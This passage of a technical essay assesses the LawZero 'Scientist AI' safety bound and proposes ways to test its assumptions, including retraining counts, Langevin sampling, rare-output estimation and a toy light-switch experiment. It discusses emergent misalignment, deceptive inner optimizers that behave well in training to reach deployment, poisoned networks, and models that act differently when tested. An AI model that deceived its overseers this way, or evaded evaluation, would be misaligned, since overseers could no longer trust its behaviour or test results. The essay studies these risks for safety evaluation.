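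Later experiments suggest why the behavior spreads. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and tried to confine the damage to medicine. They succeeded only when they penalized changes in the model's behavior on other subjects. General misbehavior fit the data more efficiently than the narrow kind and was more stable when they disturbed the weights. Both properties can steer training, so here a training-visible feature accompanied broad misbehavior, as it would if K_B(t) were large.

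LawZero replies that these models had first learned to imitate human text, which Bengio and colleagues see as a source of unwanted goals. If a model has learned to write like many kinds of people, including malicious ones, a small change might be enough to make it write like a malicious person everywhere. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified internal features linked to morally dubious characters in the training text, and could strengthen or weaken the misbehavior by adjusting those features.

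One of Betley and colleagues' control experiments also favors LawZero's approach. A model was trained on the same kind of insecure code, but the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. The context apparently changed what the model learned from the code. LawZero marks the source of every claim for a similar reason.

The reply is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a predictor trained LawZero's way. A Scientist AI would also have to model malicious people to predict what they write. If the processing step wrongly marked thousands of one liar's statements about medicine as facts, the network might learn only that those statements are true, or it might learn to answer factual questions on any subject as the liar would. The fine-tuning experiment mentioned earlier could be misleading here, because a model already trained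 by imitation might fail even if a predictor trained from scratch would pass.

The 20% figure is not an estimate of C_bad either, because it counts answers from a fine-tuned model, not dangerous predictors.

### Inner optimizers

Another objection is that a network trained only to predict might develop goals of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, pointed out that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, searching for outputs that serve an internal objective. This objective need not match the training loss. In the most worrying case, the network predicts accurately during training because doing so helps it reach deployment, where it can pursue its objective.

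Bengio and colleagues answer that their bound doesn't depend on why a predictor errs. Whether or not the predictor contains an inner optimizer, a difficult harm gets through only if the predictor makes the same rare, coordinated errors.

The bound covers inner optimizers, but the argument that its factors are small may not account for them. An inner optimizer is a shared cause of thousands of errors, so the argument depends on how many low-loss networks contain one. Training may also favour networks that search and plan, because those abilities help with hard predictions. If a fixed fraction of such networks have harmful objectives, favouring these abilities would also make a dangerous predictor more likely.

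Errors confined to questions with little training weight barely raise the total loss, so the resulting deviations need not be high-loss, although Bengio and colleagues describe them that way. If those questions never appear in training, the errors produce no gradient.

As another defense, the predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it cannot store a plan. It could still work out the same plan each time from the same weights, especially if the context for a question includes earlier answers. The companion component's readable statements may also expose a hidden strategy, but only if the network puts it into words.

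Another reply is that training is gradual. A network would probably plan badly before it planned well. A bad planner would sometimes mistake a training question for a real one and distort its answer. This would raise the loss, so the next update would weaken the planning. The update could instead make the network better at telling training from deployment, but it seems simpler to stop distorting answers than to learn when distortion is safe. The argument is weaker if the network predicts honestly until it is skilled enough to deceive, because training would then have no distorted answers to correct.

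## Testing the assumptions and reading the results

The case that R_shell and C_bad are small rests mostly on arguments so far, so measurements would help. Nobody can compute either factor directly. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments can refute a claim that R_shell is small but cannot certify it on their own.

Under the proposal for refuting the claim, developers would first sample random networks and trained networks separately to find out which loss bands each group falls into. They would then search narrow bands for dangerous predictors, especially the bands where training usually ends. If they found many dangerous predictors in one band, R_shell would not be small.

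The search has to sample each network with a known probability. We can make dangerous predictors by training networks to understate harm, but even a thousand of those would show only that such networks exist. R_shell is a share under the initialization distribution, so bad examples can't refute a small value unless we know how likely initialization was to produce them.

Testers also need a way to recognize a dangerous predictor. The definition of "dangerous" relies on the honest posterior, which nobody can compute for the real world, so testers have to use a substitute. That could be a simulated world small enough to compute the posterior exactly, or a set of planted hazards whose true effects the testers know.

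### Repeating the training run

The most direct test is to repeat the whole training run with new random numbers and count the dangerous predictors. This estimates the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, which is the left-hand side of Theorem 5.26, without measuring either factor on the right.

If a share p of runs end in a dangerous predictor, then n independent runs all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, a developer needs enough clean runs that such a streak would have been unlikely at p = 1%:

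0.99^n ≤ 0.05

This first holds at n = 299. If the test catches only half of dangerous predictors, 0.995 replaces 0.99, and the developer needs 598 clean runs.

| Claim about the dangerous share | Clean runs needed, perfect test | Clean runs needed, test that catches half |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 598 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 6 million |

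Suppose one training run of a frontier model, one of the most capable, costs $100 million. Then 299 runs, which would support only the weakest claim in the table, would cost about $30 billion. If each run took three months and used the developer's whole data center, all 299 would take about 75 years.

The developer would learn much more from a failure than from a pass. If the true share of dangerous predictors were one in a million, the chance of finding even one in 299 runs would be about 0.03%. A single confirmed case would therefore be strong evidence against any claim that the share is that small.

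A modest number of clean runs can still rule out gross failure. In the earlier example, there is a 10% chance that the assumptions are false, and if they are, 5% of runs produce a dangerous predictor. With a perfect test, 45 clean runs would be about ten times less likely if the assumptions were false, so the chance that they are false would drop from 10% to about 1%. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor would fall from 0.5% to about 0.05%. This improvement seems well worth having, but it depends on the 5% figure. If false assumptions led to a dangerous predictor in only 1 run in 1,000, 45 clean runs would hardly change either probability.

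Using small networks makes it practical to sample many more training runs, as in the experiments by Mingard and colleagues. But a small network may be unable to represent complex patterns of error that a large one could, so finding no failures in small networks is weaker evidence about a frontier model than one might expect from the number of runs.

### Sampling networks with the same loss

Retraining can't measure R_shell, which concerns random networks that happen to have a given loss. Drawing random weights until a network lands in a low-loss band is infeasible.

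Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated the probability that a random draw from the model's initialization distribution would land in the region around the trained weights where the network gives nearly the same answers, to within 0.01 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their estimate was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

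A loss band is larger than this region because it contains every network with a similar loss, however far apart their weights are. But even if the band held 10^100,000,000 separate regions of this size, random draws would hit one only once in 10^260,000,000 tries.

The estimate is rough. To measure the region, Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights, pick random directions, and find how far they can go in each before the model's answers change too much. The volume depends on this distance raised to the power of the number of weights, so a direction in which they can go 1% farther counts about 10^134,000 times as much. A few rare directions therefore dominate the average, and a sample usually misses them, which makes the estimated volume far too small. Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for this, but they say it is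 still unclear how close they are to the true value.

A more promising approach is to move through low-loss networks in small steps. Bengio and colleagues suggest stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent. With w for the network's weights, each step is

new w = w − h × gradient of U(w) + √(2h) × noise

where h is a small step size, the noise is an independent standard normal number for each weight, and

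U(w) = β × loss(w) − ln(initialization density at w)

The gradient pulls the network towards low loss, while the noise keeps it moving. With small enough steps and enough time, the process visits each setting of the weights with a frequency proportional to

initialization density × e^(−β × loss)

A larger β keeps the process at lower losses. Two networks with equal loss have the same second factor, so the process visits them in proportion to how likely initialization is to produce them. Its samples within a narrow band of losses therefore resemble random networks with losses in that band. The share of dangerous networks among these samples estimates μ(A | B), whose largest value is R_shell.

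Scherlis and Belrose point out that the process samples correctly in principle, but only with an unrealistically long mixing time, which is how long it must run before its samples no longer depend on where it started. If it starts at a trained network, it may stay near that network for the whole experiment. A thousand samples could then be little better than one, and finding no dangerous predictors among them would be almost no evidence about how common such predictors are.

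Testers could check for this by starting some runs at ordinary trained networks and others at networks deliberately made dangerous. If the first group stayed safe and the second stayed dangerous, neither would show the true share. If both groups settled on the same share, the result would be more credible, though both could still have missed the same part of the band.

Bengio and colleagues also mention methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level. Pakman and colleagues used one of these methods in the comparison of trained and random networks described earlier, but only on small networks.

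### Predicting danger from gradients and curvature

Bengio and colleagues propose a separate test of K_B(t), the term in Theorem B.10 for how much the features that guide training reveal about danger. Testers would collect predictors with nearly equal loss and label each one safe or dangerous, using a stand-in for the real harm. They would then check whether gradients, remaining errors, curvature or the state of the training algorithm predict the label. If any of these predicted it well, that would indicate a large K_B(t).

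Suppose 2% of the random networks in a band are dangerous, and a classifier finds that 40% of the networks with a certain combination of features are. Danger is 20 times as common among those networks as in the whole band, so K_B(t) is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. If the classifier finds no such combination, the result is harder to interpret, because K_B(t) depends on the most revealing combination of features, which the classifier may have missed.

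When 2% of the band is dangerous, K_B(t) can't exceed ln 50, or about 3.9, because no group can be more than 100% dangerous. One small experiment therefore can't show that K_B(t) stays small when dangerous predictors are extremely rare. Testers would have to vary the number of errors the harm requires and measure how K_B(t) grows. The argument for rarity holds only if K_B(t) grows more slowly than ln(1/p), where p is the dangerous share of the band.

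In a precedent for this kind of test, Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with about 3.4 million weights to misclassify a separate set of images while keeping its training loss low. Like the deliberately bad networks described earlier, this "poisoned" network occupied a smaller region than a normal one. The researchers could detect the difference without using any of the images the network was trained to misclassify.

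If networks with hidden faults occupy smaller regions, random initialization is less likely to produce them, which helps R_shell. But the shape of the loss around a network then reveals something about its faults, which makes K_B(t) larger even if training steers away from the faulty networks.

The result also depends on when the networks are tested. The poisoned network had the larger region for much of training, and its region became smaller than the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps. A test at an earlier step would have led to the wrong conclusion.

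### Testing a finished predictor

A developer who can train a predictor only once can still test it with many questions. The calculation is the same as for retraining, but it counts test questions instead of training runs. Suppose a deployment will release 10,000 answers, and the developer wants at most a 1% chance that any of them is a serious failure. Each answer's chance of serious failure can then be at most about one in a million, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million test questions without a failure.

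Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the general argument about safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose we start with no opinion about how often a system fails, treating every failure rate as equally likely, and it then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

After a year of perfect operation, the chance of another perfect year is only 50%. By the same formula, a predictor that has passed 10,000 test questions has about a 1% chance of answering a million more without a failure. To be more confident, we need a reason to have expected a low failure rate before the test began. The arguments about rare dangerous predictors are meant to provide that reason, so testing can't replace them.

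When harm requires many errors, random testing is more likely to find one of them. For example, if a predictor misjudges 10,000 of a million possible questions about harm, 299 questions chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one that it gets wrong. But one wrong answer wouldn't show whether the errors could combine to cause harm. To find out, testers would have to ask related questions, such as ones about the other steps of the same plan.

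A test's value also depends on what the developer does when a predictor fails it. Suppose 3 in 1,000 training runs produce a dangerous predictor and the test catches two of those three. Discarding every predictor that fails reduces the dangerous share to about 1 in 1,000. The remaining dangerous predictors are the ones the test misses, so repeating it adds no assurance. If the developer instead keeps adjusting the training method until its predictors pass, the adjustments may favor faults that the test can't detect.

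Models may also recognize when people are testing them and behave differently, so a clean test doesn't guarantee the same behavior in use.

### Estimating rare outputs

Researchers have tried to estimate very small failure probabilities without waiting for failures to happen. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would be a model's top choice for the next token when the input was a random string, such as hexadecimal digits or jumbled English words.

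The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the probability of each output token, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

One group of methods uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the rare output is common, then weights each input by its original probability divided by its altered probability. Suppose the altered distribution produces the output half the time, and the inputs that cause it are 500,000 times as common as they were originally. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/500,000, or one in a million.

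Wu and Hilton also tried a way to estimate how often a model produces a rare output without finding an input that produces it. They ran the model on ordinary random inputs, split each internal state into two parts, and recombined parts from different inputs. This can turn 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic states that would produce the output. The method treats the two parts as independent, although it only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

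Importance sampling gave the best estimates, with recombination second. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods like recombination, because importance sampling fails when triggering inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that uses a cryptographic hash to turn its input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A predictor that misjudged harm only after an obscure phrase could pose a similar problem.

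The ranking also depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, which their scoring rule can't handle, so they adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer wouldn't know the true probabilities. When they reran the comparison without this adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest outputs, so an estimate of zero from such a method is poor evidence that a failure can't happen.

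Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It takes a collection of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target output, makes variations of them, and repeats. If each round keeps 10%, nine rounds reach a one-in-a-billion event.

This method's estimates were centered closer to the true values than those of the other methods, while recombination's were usually too high, especially for the rarest outputs. Which method did better depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates heavily, recombination could do better because its errors were usually in the cautious direction. That is probably the more relevant comparison for a safety test.

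The errors were large, with a spread that ranged across target tokens from a factor of about 4 to a factor of more than 1,000 (0.6 to 3.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). An underestimate by a factor of 1,000 is an error of 6.9 in log-odds, three times the whole deployment budget of 2.3 in the earlier example. Even the reference values are uncertain for the rarest outputs, because an output with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion samples. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence rather than safety certification.

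A single token is also very different from a harmful plan. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviors people worry about probably involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) partly addresses this by sampling whole answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then reweighting them to estimate how often the original would give harmful ones.

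In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from ordinary tests. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model responds with some unwanted behavior, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probabilities they find rise predictably as they try more queries, and they use this trend to forecast how high they will go with up to 1,000 times as many queries. A company that had tested 10,000 queries could forecast the highest probability among 10 million. The forecast is useful for planning a deployment, but it assumes that the trend continues, and a failure tied to one unusual kind of question might not follow it.

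Researchers may eventually be able to estimate rare outputs from a network's weights, without running it on samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple layered networks, but its method has good guarantees only for networks at initialization. R_shell also concerns random networks, but those in the low-loss bands are so unlike typical random draws that the guarantees probably wouldn't apply to them. The paper suggests treating a trained network's weights as partly structured and partly random, and leaves the details to future work.

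### An experiment with a harmless event

A small experiment could test both factors now, using a simulated light coming on as the harmful event, H. The design is original, and its numbers are illustrative.

In each simulated deployment, the system may release up to 1,000 messages. Sixteen of them are "red", and releasing one doubles the odds that the light comes on. The others have no effect. Small networks learn to predict the light from a fixed set of past records. The simulated world has few enough possible rules that a computer can calculate the honest posterior exactly, and there are enough records to show which messages are red.

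Doubling the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds, so an accurate network with a guardrail limit of 0.35 withholds all 16 red messages. A network is dangerous if its guardrail releases enough of them to exceed A_safe. For an A_safe of 1.0, 2.3 or 5.0, it must release at least two, four or eight red messages, respectively. The computer can check every message, so it doesn't miss any dangerous networks.

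To test R_shell, the experimenter samples random networks in several loss bands, using Langevin dynamics for the low-loss bands, and records how the share of dangerous networks changes as more errors are needed to cause the harm. Suppose networks in a low-loss band wrongly release 10% of the red messages on average. The table compares two ways this could happen. Either each network makes unrelated errors, or one network in ten releases every red message and the rest release none.

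| Red messages needed for danger | Dangerous share, unrelated errors | Dangerous share, common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.006% | 10% |

If the share stayed roughly constant as the number of messages rose, networks would be making these errors together, which would count against a small R_shell. A steep fall would support the argument for rarity. The experimenter should report each band separately, since untrained guardrails may release everything.

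To test C_bad, the experimenter also trains thousands of networks from independent random weights and compares them with the sampled networks in the same band. If 1% of the sampled networks and 10% of the trained ones are dangerous, C_bad is at least about 10. A factor that grew with the number of errors required would be more worrying. For example, the sampled share might fall from 6.8% to 0.006%, as in the middle column, while the trained share stayed at 6.8%. The factor would then rise from 1 to more than 1,000, and choosing a harm that takes more errors would not make trained networks any less likely to be dangerous. Measuring a share as small as 0.006% would take at least 50,000 independent samples, which is feasible only if the networks are small.

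The same networks could be used to check whether gradients or curvature predict which ones are dangerous.

The experiment also needs a group in which training breaks the rule against selecting for consequences. At regular intervals, the experimenter would deploy several saved versions of a network in the simulation and continue training whichever one turned on the light most often. This should produce more dangerous networks. If it didn't, the experiment would be too insensitive for us to conclude much from a low C_bad in the main group.

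Finally, the experimenter could repeat everything with networks 10 and 100 times as large. If C_bad rose with size in the low-loss bands, a reassuring result from the small networks would be a poor guide to a frontier model. If C_bad stayed level or fell, there would be some reason to spend more on a larger test.
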